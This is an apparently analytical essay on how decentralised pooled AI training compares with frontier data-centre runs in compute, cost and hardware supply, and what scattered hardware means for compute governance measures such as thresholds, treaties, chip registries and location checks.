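Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs (the largest of their time) was growing about fivefold a year.

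If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year. The number of years n needed to close a thousandfold gap is then:

4ⁿ = 1,000, so n = log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which would be consistent with a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, decentralised training would catch up around the start of 2031. The estimate depends heavily on the growth rate. If decentralised runs grew tenfold a year, closing the gap would take ten years.

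Growth already seems to have slowed. At 20-fold growth, the largest decentralised run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by late 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest of that year's runs with a known total, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, no more than the top of Epoch AI's range a year earlier. But a larger run may be under way or unreported.

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest known training run in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. The known gap is therefore still about a thousandfold, but the real one is probably wider because companies rarely publish their totals. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest now use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 9,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Even if pooled runs resumed growing 20-fold a year, they would take about six and a half years to catch up if frontier runs kept growing fivefold.

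Fast growth was easier when training runs were tiny, because renting a few servers could multiply a project's computing power. At $4.18 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, 6 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $1.8 million. Two more years of 20-fold annual growth would raise the cost to $700 million. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total.

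Epoch AI expects the supply of hardware to limit growth. It estimates that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large, which would allow training runs with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute if the runs also last longer. It also estimates that the current growth could continue for 3 to 6 years. That period looks too long, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Epoch AI may have used the rate at which the gap closes, which is fourfold a year and would give 3 to 6 years. The correction strengthens its conclusion that decentralised training won't catch up this decade, because even after a 5,000-fold increase, the hardware would run out with the gap still about 20-fold.

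The growth of frontier training runs might slow too. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) estimated that a three-month run of more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be inefficient even in a data centre, because moving data between and within chips would take longer than the arithmetic. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that size in about a year. However, much larger batches could raise the limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Pools also face the same problem at a far smaller scale, because their connections are slow.

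### Where the range starts

The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was Templar, which trained Covenant-72B. Epoch AI put Templar's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

Templar's stated speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s doesn't fit the estimate of 30- to 3,000-fold growth. Folding@home, the volunteer project behind the lower figure, was less than three times as fast as Templar at that speed. A frontier data centre, which is roughly what the upper figure represents, is only about 330 times as fast. The range would make sense if Templar ran at a tenth of the stated speed, or 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because the data centre would then be about 3,000 times as fast. The lower speed is also more plausible, since Templar could have finished training Covenant-72B in six days at the stated speed.

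Data centres have grown since then. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, had the computing power of 1,112,000 H100s in August 2026. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for the earlier comparison (8-bit training at 30% of peak speed), it could sustain about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly twice as much as the earlier data centre.

### How many people would volunteer?

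Folding@home reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, that speed would give:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues, and the GPUs provided about 94% of its speed. Epoch AI notes that the project's total computing power was similar to that used for GPT-4 and Llama 3. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the total directly to AI, because protein simulation is a very different kind of work. Folding@home's PCs could also work independently of each other.

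In another respect, the comparison understates what volunteers could offer now. Folding@home's GPUs averaged about 8 trillion FLOP/s each. An RTX 3090 peaks at 71 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so 280,000 of them would be faster than Folding@home was even if they ran at 20% of that peak.

It is less certain that so many people would join, or stay for 100 days. Folding@home's peak came in spring 2020, when volunteers wanted to help with coronavirus research, and an AI start-up can't count on the same goodwill.

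### What bitcoin's $30 billion would buy

Epoch AI based the upper end of its range on the value of bitcoin's mining equipment. It multiplied the network's speed, about 943 exahashes per second, by IREN's cost of $30 million per exahash and got roughly $30 billion. That would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The comparison is in dollars because bitcoin machines can't train models. By IREN's figures, the machines account for about $18 billion of the total and the sites for $10 billion. The sites' electricity supply is more valuable for AI than the comparison implies. At IREN's assumed 15 megawatts per exahash per second, the whole bitcoin network would draw about 14 gigawatts, compared with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. But converting the mining sites wouldn't enlarge a pool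 of home PCs.

Bitcoin shows that a network with no central owner can attract tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment if it pays well enough. A training network would need either a coin in similar demand or paying customers. Even then, professionals might own most of the hardware. *Lattice* (2026), a proposal for a new cryptocurrency, claims that bitcoin's machines are concentrated in a few thousand industrial facilities.

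The upper end is also less impressive than it was. An investment the size of bitcoin's would fall slightly short of the estimated $35.8 billion cost of Colossus 2, a data centre that already exists.

### How much AI hardware is spare?

Epoch AI also put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 analysis by the group, gives 20.2 million sold through 2025. Epoch AI reports that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13.5 million of those were new. It also reports that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 2026 would add about 34 million and bring the total to more than 50 million.

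These totals count chips that manufacturers have delivered, including some that aren't yet running. Most of this capacity is also unavailable to a pool, because five large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else owned about 5.9 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

Some of this capacity is idle at any moment. AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their maximum power, partly because of idle time and maintenance. If a fifth of the 5.9 million H100-equivalents were available, the pool would have about 1.2 million, slightly more than Colossus 2. That estimate is very generous, because chips under repair can't be used, a long training run can't make much use of scattered idle hours, and paying customers were competing for spare H100s in 2026.

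### Mining networks in H100-equivalents

Miners are a better guide to what independent owners would contribute, because many use gaming cards and they have to be paid. Basu estimated that the Pearl network was equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090s. Each 3090 has a peak speed of 71 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 989 trillion for an H100, so together they would have the peak speed of about 23,000 H100s.

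The network's speed can also be converted using the H100's mining rate. Basu gives a rate of 500 to 700 trillion guesses per second for an H100, so matching the whole network's 24 million trillion would take 34,000 to 48,000 H100s. This conversion is closer to the unit in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which defines H100-equivalents by the speed of 8-bit operations, because Pearl's miners multiply 8-bit whole numbers. For training, 23,000 is the better figure, since the RTX 3090 has no circuits for the 8-bit formats that newer chips train with.

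Other gaming cards cause the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, but by the 16-bit speed that Vast.ai lists for the RTX 4090, 100 of those cards equal only 17 H100s. The figure depends on the number format and on how precisely the card adds up its results.

The table uses 16-bit speeds for the pools. The Ethereum row assumes every miner had an RTX 3090, which overstates the pool's computing power because many had older cards that are much slower at AI work.

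| Network or site | Peak speed in H100s | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 40 | 0.004% |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 112 | 0.01% |
| Pearl miners, May 2026 | 23,000 | 2% |
| Ethereum miners, September 2022 | Up to 520,000 | 47% |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 100% |

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest data centres had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Pearl's miners would have had about 8% of that. By either conversion, Pearl also had less computing power than Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Pearl's miners used an estimated 112 megawatts, equal to 12% of Colossus 2's power capacity, but had about 2% of its computing power.

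The table may overstate how far behind the pools are, because a data centre need not devote all its chips to one model, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* points out. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor. But the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a pool would have to more than triple every year to keep up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in late 2025 that the largest single training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents two years later.

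### What could Pearl's cards train?

Suppose all 320,000 cards trained one model for 100 days at 20% of their peak speed, which is at the low end for language models:

320,000 × 71 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 20% × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That would be four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. But cards on home connections would fall well short of it, because they couldn't exchange data fast enough.

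At 20 tokens per parameter, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 570 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy needs the memory of at least 380 RTX 3090s, so the pool could hold about 840 copies. Each copy would have to process about 1,570 tokens per second for training to finish in 100 days.

If the model's layers were as wide as GPT-3's, the activation for one token would be about 25 kilobytes at 16 bits. For every token, a card in the middle of the chain would send that much forward and a gradient of the same size back, so it would have to upload about 620 megabits per second. A typical home connection can upload 60 megabits per second, so the pool would run at about a tenth of the planned speed and reach only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

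Compressing the activations 100-fold would solve the bandwidth problem, though researchers still dispute how much it would reduce the model's quality. Delays would remain, because a batch has to pass through 380 cards and back, which takes 76 seconds at 100 milliseconds per transfer. If the copies shared a batch as large as DeepSeek-V3's, each copy's part would take only 48 seconds to compute, and the cards would be idle more than half the time. Owners with ten cards in one rig could avoid most of this delay, because the data would cross the internet only after every tenth card.

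The 840 copies would also have to stay synchronised. By Epoch AI's rule, training them with DiLoCo would take about 3.7 times as much compute as training a single copy to the same quality. Even if the pool reached the full 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would be only about as good as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in a data centre.

The cards' owners would also have to be paid. Basu calculates that Pearl paid its miners $1.63 million a day at a coin price of $0.76. Matching that for 100 days would cost $163 million. Doing the same 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on rented H100s at 40% of peak speed would take about 28 million GPU-hours and cost $115 million at $4.18 per GPU-hour. Finishing in 100 days would require 11,500 H100s, and that many might be hard to find for rent.

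### How many gaming cards are there?

Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the debate needed a precise estimate of how much computing power consumer GPUs could contribute. No reliable estimate seems to have appeared since. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its count of Nvidia chips, and the available figures for gaming cards measure different things.

*Lattice* puts the number of GPUs suitable for mining at 10 to 20 million but gives no method. That range includes the rough estimate of 15 million cards for Ethereum's miners in 2022. Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* reports a claim by Tim Sweeney, head of Fortnite's publisher, that players' machines add up to 30 gigawatts. At 400 watts each, that would be 75 million machines, but the total includes consoles and covers all players, who are never all online at once. FAR Labs hopes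 to use 3 billion idle GPUs, which must include many that aren't gaming cards, because VoxBooster's *PC Gaming Hardware Statistics 2026*, which collects other firms' figures, cites an estimate of only 936 million people who play games on a PC.

Few of them own a card that is very useful for training. The same page cites an April 2026 survey of people who use Steam, an online games shop. The most common card in the survey was the RTX 3060, a mid-range model from 2021.

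Still, the world may well have enough good cards. Matching Colossus 2's peak speed would take about 6.7 million RTX 4090s or 15.5 million RTX 3090s. If one PC player in a hundred had a card as fast as an RTX 4090, those cards would together have the peak speed of about 1.6 million H100s. If one in a hundred of those owners joined a pool, the pool would have the speed of 16,000 H100s, less than the Pearl network. Both percentages are guesses, and the second may be optimistic for a project that doesn't pay participants. At the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, Folding@home had 280,000 GPUs, or about three for every 10,000 of today's PC players.

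## What does scattered hardware do to the monitoring of AI training?

Scattered hardware has so far made little practical difference to the monitoring of AI training. Current laws rely on developers to report their own training compute, and every pooled run with a known total has been far too small to trigger their strictest duties. Scattered hardware would be a bigger problem for tougher rules, because most proposals for them assume that inspectors can find the chips.

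### Why hardware became a point of control

A government that wants to influence AI development could try to control data, algorithms, researchers or computing hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that hardware is the most practical of these because it has four properties:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the building that holds them draws a lot of electricity.
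- It is excludable. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds.
- It comes from very few suppliers. One company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds.

Sastry and colleagues rate data, algorithms and researchers lower than hardware on all four counts. A finished model is also hard to detect, and it is harder to control than its training. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments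 to be able to halt the most advanced AI development. But a government that only wants safety tests also has reason to act before a model exists, because it has to know who is training what.

Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips. They add in a footnote that training spread over many sites or weaker hardware might be harder to detect. The table applies their four properties to a frontier data centre, a mining farm the size of Hive's old fleet, and a pool of home computers.

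| Property | Frontier data centre | Former mining farm, 38,000 cards | Ten thousand gaming PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes, nearly a gigawatt at one site | The site is, but not what it computes | Barely, about 5 megawatts across 10,000 homes |
| Excludable | Yes, through the owner or the chip supplier | Yes, until the owner sells the cards | Mainly through whoever organises the pool |
| Quantifiable | Yes | Roughly, because the cards vary so much | The training run is, but the hardware keeps changing |
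| Few suppliers | Yes | No help with cards already sold | Helps only with new cards |

A mining farm uses more electricity than a data center of H100s with the same computing power, which makes it easier to find. If all 38,000 cards were RTX 3090s drawing 350 watts each, they would use about 13 megawatts. H100 servers with the same peak speed would use about 3.5 megawatts, at the 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server that Sastry and colleagues cite. The electricity company would know about either site. But Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A farm that switched from mining to training might look much the same from outside.

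A gaming PC under full load uses about 500 watts, less than a fan heater, so its electricity bill wouldn't reveal that it is training AI. Anyone who knows a model's size and the number of training tokens can still estimate the total compute with the 6-FLOP rule, regardless of who owns the cards. Measuring the hardware is harder. Machines joined and left throughout the Pluralis-8B run, so the size of the cluster kept changing.

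The supply of gaming cards is about as concentrated as that of data-centre chips, since Nvidia designs most of them and relies on the same few factories. But data-centre chips mostly go to large, known customers, while shops sell gaming cards to millions of people and owners resell them. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than ones that companies have already sold. Ethereum's former mining cards have already been sold, so tracking them can't start at the factory.

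### Who has to comply?

A compute threshold can apply to a training run or to the hardware. The European and Californian laws apply to runs. The US executive order of 2023 covered both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, proposes a treaty that would cover both too. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities.

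| Rule | Threshold for a training run | Threshold for hardware | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | The model's provider | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | The developer, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Took effect in January 2026 |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 100 gigabits per second | Developers and owners of clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
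| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP for monitoring, 10²⁴ for a ban | 16 H100-equivalents | Member states, which must enforce it at home | Proposal only |

The two laws place duties on whoever develops the model, so a company that organises a pooled run can't avoid them on the grounds that other people own the machines. No pooled run with a known compute total has reached either law's threshold. The largest, Covenant-72B, used about a twentieth of the EU figure and a two-hundredth of California's. A pooled model below the EU threshold may still be regulated, because the EU also has lighter duties for smaller general-purpose models. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, and according to Ansari, the study for its research centre by Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP.

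Ansari also finds that the EU's rules, the US order and Britain's voluntary system all relied on developers' own figures. None included an independent technical way to check those figures or detect undeclared training runs. A company can therefore also evade a reporting duty by training secretly in one building. Scattering the hardware mainly weakens a form of inspection that these rules don't yet use.

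The revoked US order had a hardware test, set at 10²⁰ operations per second, but it covered only machines in a single data centre. Reaching that threshold would take roughly 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit speeds. No mining farm came close to that, and the test would not have covered a pool of home PCs of any size.

### What a limit of 16 H100s would cover

Scher and colleagues chose a far lower limit of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than most hobbyists can afford. On optimistic assumptions (8-bit numbers at half of peak speed), these chips would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller, unregistered set could therefore train small models, but reaching the banned level would be impractically slow.

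The treaty would require countries to put any cluster that exceeds either 15,824 trillion FLOP/s or 1,280 gigabytes of GPU memory in a declared facility open to inspectors. A gaming PC with one RTX 4090 runs at 165 trillion FLOP/s, about a hundredth of the permitted speed. On the same assumptions as the 16 H100s, it would take nearly two years to reach even the monitoring threshold, if the model fitted in its memory.

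A large mining farm would be far above the limit. The draft treaty's definition of AI chips may include hardware built for other purposes if owners can effectively repurpose it. It takes 223 RTX 3090s to exceed the limit on speed, but only 54 to exceed the limit on memory, which is fewer than five rigs of twelve cards. Even if Hive's 38,000 cards had averaged a tenth of an RTX 3090's speed, their combined speed would have been 17 times the limit. The farm would have to register whether or not it did any AI work, because the test is what the chips could do. Bitcoin's ASICs would presumably be exempt, since they can't run AI.

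The memory limit could also apply to some unlikely places. A gaming café with 54 RTX 4090s would exceed it. Scher and colleagues correctly say that nobody would exceed it with a few old consoles at home, but a university lab or an esports venue could.

The definition counts a pool's machines together if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Pluralis-8B had the peak speed of 40 H100s and INTELLECT-1 used up to 112, so both would have been covered clusters, although most of Pluralis-8B's contributors were individually far below the limit. These two runs and Covenant-72B all exceeded 10²² FLOP, so they would also have needed written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the training facility. A pool has no such facility, and moving thousands of home PCs into one would be impractical, so in practice the treaty would forbid pooled runs of this size unless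 it made an exception for them.

Other proposals are less strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which set numerical thresholds. Two of those four would regulate clusters starting at 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 100 or 1,000 H100s. The mining farm could still exceed those thresholds, but Pluralis-8B would not.

### Would anyone notice a scattered run?

Kryś and colleagues are concerned that training methods needing less communication could let frontier training happen where governments aren't monitoring it. In their account, governments can watch it now because it takes place in a few large data centres with a few known owners.

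Barnett reports that most of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Their own limit of 16 H100-equivalents is well below what they think authorities can easily find, and they accept that enforcing it would be a challenge.

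Public information about large sites is also incomplete. The public data set behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) probably covers only 10% to 20% of the systems that meet its definition. It includes an estimated 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's own AI chips, and it has a matching machine for only about half of the largest training runs. Governments can demand records that researchers can't, so these gaps don't limit what a state could find out. Still, they make the contrast between visible data centres and invisible pools less sharp.

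Both Barnett and Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. If a country had enough chips, it could register 95% of them and still have enough left over for a dangerous training run. More than 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and even 1% of that would be more than 200,000. Any scheme to track hardware would face this problem even if there were no gaming cards.

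*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for checking what chips are used for, noted that nearly all large training runs used data-centre chips. It warned that large-scale training on consumer cards might become possible, though substantially slower and more expensive, and that regulators might then need a different approach. It also explained that its method would still work for data-centre chips split among several sites. Scattered data centres are therefore less of a threat to this kind of monitoring than unregistered chips.

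An open pool could become very large, but it would be hard to keep secret because it has to advertise to recruit strangers. Current projects are public. Pluralis put its run on a public dashboard, and Prime Intellect and Nous Research publish accounts of their runs under their own names. Much of the hardware also comes from cloud companies and GPU marketplaces, which keep records of who rented what.

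A secret run would more likely involve one organisation that already controls enough chips and spreads them over several sites. It would need no volunteers and could trust its own machines. Low-communication training methods would help such an organisation as much as they help hobbyists. I would therefore separate the worry about secret training by a single organisation from the worry about public training that nobody controls, though people often combine them.

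### Who is responsible, and who can stop it?

A court can order a data centre's owner to stop a training run, and staff can cut the power. Kryś and colleagues worry that a peer-to-peer network, in which machines coordinate directly, would have nobody to receive the order. New machines could join without anyone's approval, and the run would continue when others left. They have the same concern about running finished models. Anyone can copy an open model for free, but serving it to many people takes expensive hardware, usually in large clusters where a government can intervene. A network that spread this work over many small machines could remove that point of control too.

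The argument depends on a network with no organiser, and Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training network has been fully decentralised. Pluralis-8B was far from fully decentralised, because Pluralis could have ended the run by switching off its own machines. INTELLECT-1 also had a known organiser.

Covenant-72B comes closer to a training run with nobody in charge, because anyone could take part without permission and each participant held the whole model. If the organisers had stopped, someone might have continued training from a participant's copy. But its developers are known, and continuing without them would have required new organisers and a way to reward contributors.

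The authorities could end a pooled run by acting against its organiser, but this wouldn't recall copies of the model that participants had already downloaded. In a pipeline, each contributor has only some of the layers, so no single contributor can carry on alone, whereas methods such as DiLoCo give everyone a full copy. If the authorities also want to stop participants from carrying on with the model, the way a run divides it can matter more than how many people take part.

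Several start-ups aim to build networks that do not depend on any company. If they succeed, legal responsibility would be less clear. Thousands of card owners could each say they had contributed a tiny part, and the software's developers could say they had only published a program. Courts could still find that someone had started the run or profited from it, but identifying that person might take longer than the training itself.

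### Dividing a run among providers

Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide one training run among several cloud companies so that none of them saw enough of it to become suspicious. This resembles structuring, in which bank customers split a large cash deposit into smaller ones so that the bank doesn't have to report it. Data parallelism already splits training into similar pieces, and methods that need less communication make it easier to run those pieces in separate places.

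Splitting a training run across sites wouldn't get around the EU threshold legally, because the Act counts all the compute used to train a model, wherever it happens. The developer would still have to report the run, and splitting it would only help hide a failure to do so. A hardware threshold is easier to evade, because each site may be below the limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore count machines that work together as one cluster and forbid owners from breaking up a cluster to avoid registration. Inspectors would still have to discover that the machines were connected, which Kryś and colleagues expect to be difficult unless cloud companies share information.

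Barnett suggests that it might be enough to limit the memory of each unmonitored cluster, citing Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The memory limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same purpose.

The projects that pool gaming cards today have no reason to divide their runs to stay under the legal thresholds, because the runs are already below them and the organisers want credit for the total. The concern is a developer that is close to a threshold and wants to hide it, which so far means a wealthy company or government. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

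### Will powerful models spread more widely?

Pooling could also let more people build capable models. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if the companies that now release open models stopped doing so. Post-training is a particular concern because it suits slow connections, so a pool could improve an existing open model without having to pre-train one. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

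Kryś and colleagues answer their own concern mainly by arguing that training over slow connections doesn't reduce the computing needed. If anything, pooled runs need more, because averaging many copies of the model makes training less efficient. Large companies can also adopt any useful method that the pools develop, and Google is already a leading developer of the DiLoCo family of methods. Fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, gives wealthy companies a further advantage. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the biggest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain relevant.

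Pooled models could become harmful even if they stay behind the leading ones. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and Barnett cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction per year. At 3-fold, in less than three years a run the size of Covenant-72B could produce a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP. At 60-fold, it would take about nine months. The range is too wide to plan around either figure, but even the slow rate is a problem for a fixed compute threshold, because pools could reach abilities that regulators now associate with much larger runs without growing.

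Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion. It expects pooled runs to remain behind the frontier this decade, but says that regulators can be sure of reaching only models too large to train this way, at least if enforcement relies on large data centres. A rule might then work well for the most advanced models and poorly for those a few years behind. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the less advanced models can do and how well society has prepared for them. Kryś and colleagues suggest comparing the added risk with what people could already do by other means. By that test, today's pooled models probably add little risk, because better models trained by large companies are available to download.

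Wider access is also the purpose of these projects. Supporters want to prevent a few companies from controlling AI, and Kryś and colleagues take this benefit seriously. They also suggest that a hospital or carmaker might let a shared model learn from its records if the records never left its own computers, and that countries that don't want their data to go abroad could cooperate in the same way. A ban on pooled training would eliminate these benefits along with the risks.

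### Is this just a plan to regulate computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole approach. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that what people call AI is a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software. A related paper, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, describes AI as a general capability of such a system and traces primitive forms of it to the 1950s. If so, there is no clear line between governing AI and governing computing. In a conference abstract, Mueller concludes that proposals to govern AI often can't work or would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position and reports that Mueller calls the necessary control over computing unrealistic at best.

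Gaming cards are good evidence for Mueller's premise. The same RTX 4090 can run a game, mine a coin or train a model, and nobody can tell from a sales record which it will do. Scher and colleagues agree that no sharp line separates AI chips from other chips. They propose regulating by quantity instead of kind, arguing that hardly anyone needs the power of 16 H100s at home. Sastry and colleagues likewise recommend exempting small-scale computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy. Mueller's conclusion seems too strong for today's frontier data centres, because a government can keep track of the few hundred largest sites without watching every computer.

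This argument becomes more convincing the lower the threshold has to go. Running continuously at 40% of its peak speed, an RTX 4090 does about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, about 1/4,800 of the EU threshold. Algorithms that became 3 times more efficient each year would close that gap in nearly eight years, and a 60-fold yearly gain would close it in about two. These dates are extrapolations rather than forecasts, because progress measured on large models may not carry over to small ones and the card's 24 gigabytes of memory would remain an obstacle. Barnett accepts that control through hardware would probably fail if one consumer card could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers, and they say it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research into more efficient algorithms instead, so that the threshold never has to fall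 that far. This would require policing what researchers may study and publish.

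## Which rules and technical measures could still work?

Rules that depend on finding the hardware can cover data centres and could probably cover a future mining farm, but they couldn't realistically cover millions of home PCs whose owners already have the cards. For home PCs, a government would have to rely mainly on obligations for whoever organises a training run or releases the model, and on preparing for capable models to spread anyway.

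| Measure | Mining farm or small cluster | Home PCs with cards already sold | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes, if owners must declare older cards | No | Possible soon |
| Location checks | Only for recent data-centre chips | No | In early use |
| Export controls | Mainly when hardware crosses a border | No | In use |
| Customer identification | Yes, if the owner rents out machines | Only through a marketplace | In use for some cloud customers |
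| Registration of clusters | Yes | No | Proposed |
| Duties on organisers | Yes | Yes, if the run has an organiser | In law for the largest models |
| Duties at release | Yes | Yes, if someone identifiable publishes the model | In law for the largest models |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Only through people who work on the run | Partly in law |
| Preparation for wider access | Yes | Yes | Uneven |

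### Chip registries

A chip registry gives every chip a number and records each change of owner from the factory to the scrapyard. Manufacturers, dealers and owners would have to report to it. Ansari rates it as achievable in the near term because it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, which also makes a registry more feasible.

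A registry of cards already sold would depend on owners reporting them. A mining company could do this easily, since it already needs an inventory for its accounts. Asking gamers to do the same would create a national list of people with expensive PCs, which second-hand sales would soon make inaccurate.

A narrower registry could record only bulk sales. It would have recorded Hive's large purchase in 2021 without listing any gamers. It would help with the next mining boom, but not with cards left over from the last one.

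Some governments are starting with data centres. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are a way to detect smuggling. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so:

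greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow down its location. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause delays.

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing the research group CSET, reports that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building, and it does not show what the chip is computing.

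Nvidia already has a tool for this, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections. A program on each server reads operating data and sends it to Nvidia. The tool supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), which adds that Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the requirement or explained exactly how it will check locations during audits. The cards Ethereum miners used in 2022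 are all older than these generations.

The US Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia didn't confirm this, but its own tool is now better evidence about feasibility than either statement. It's still unclear how well the tool works against an owner who wants to deceive it.

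The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and it has passed one every year for half a century.

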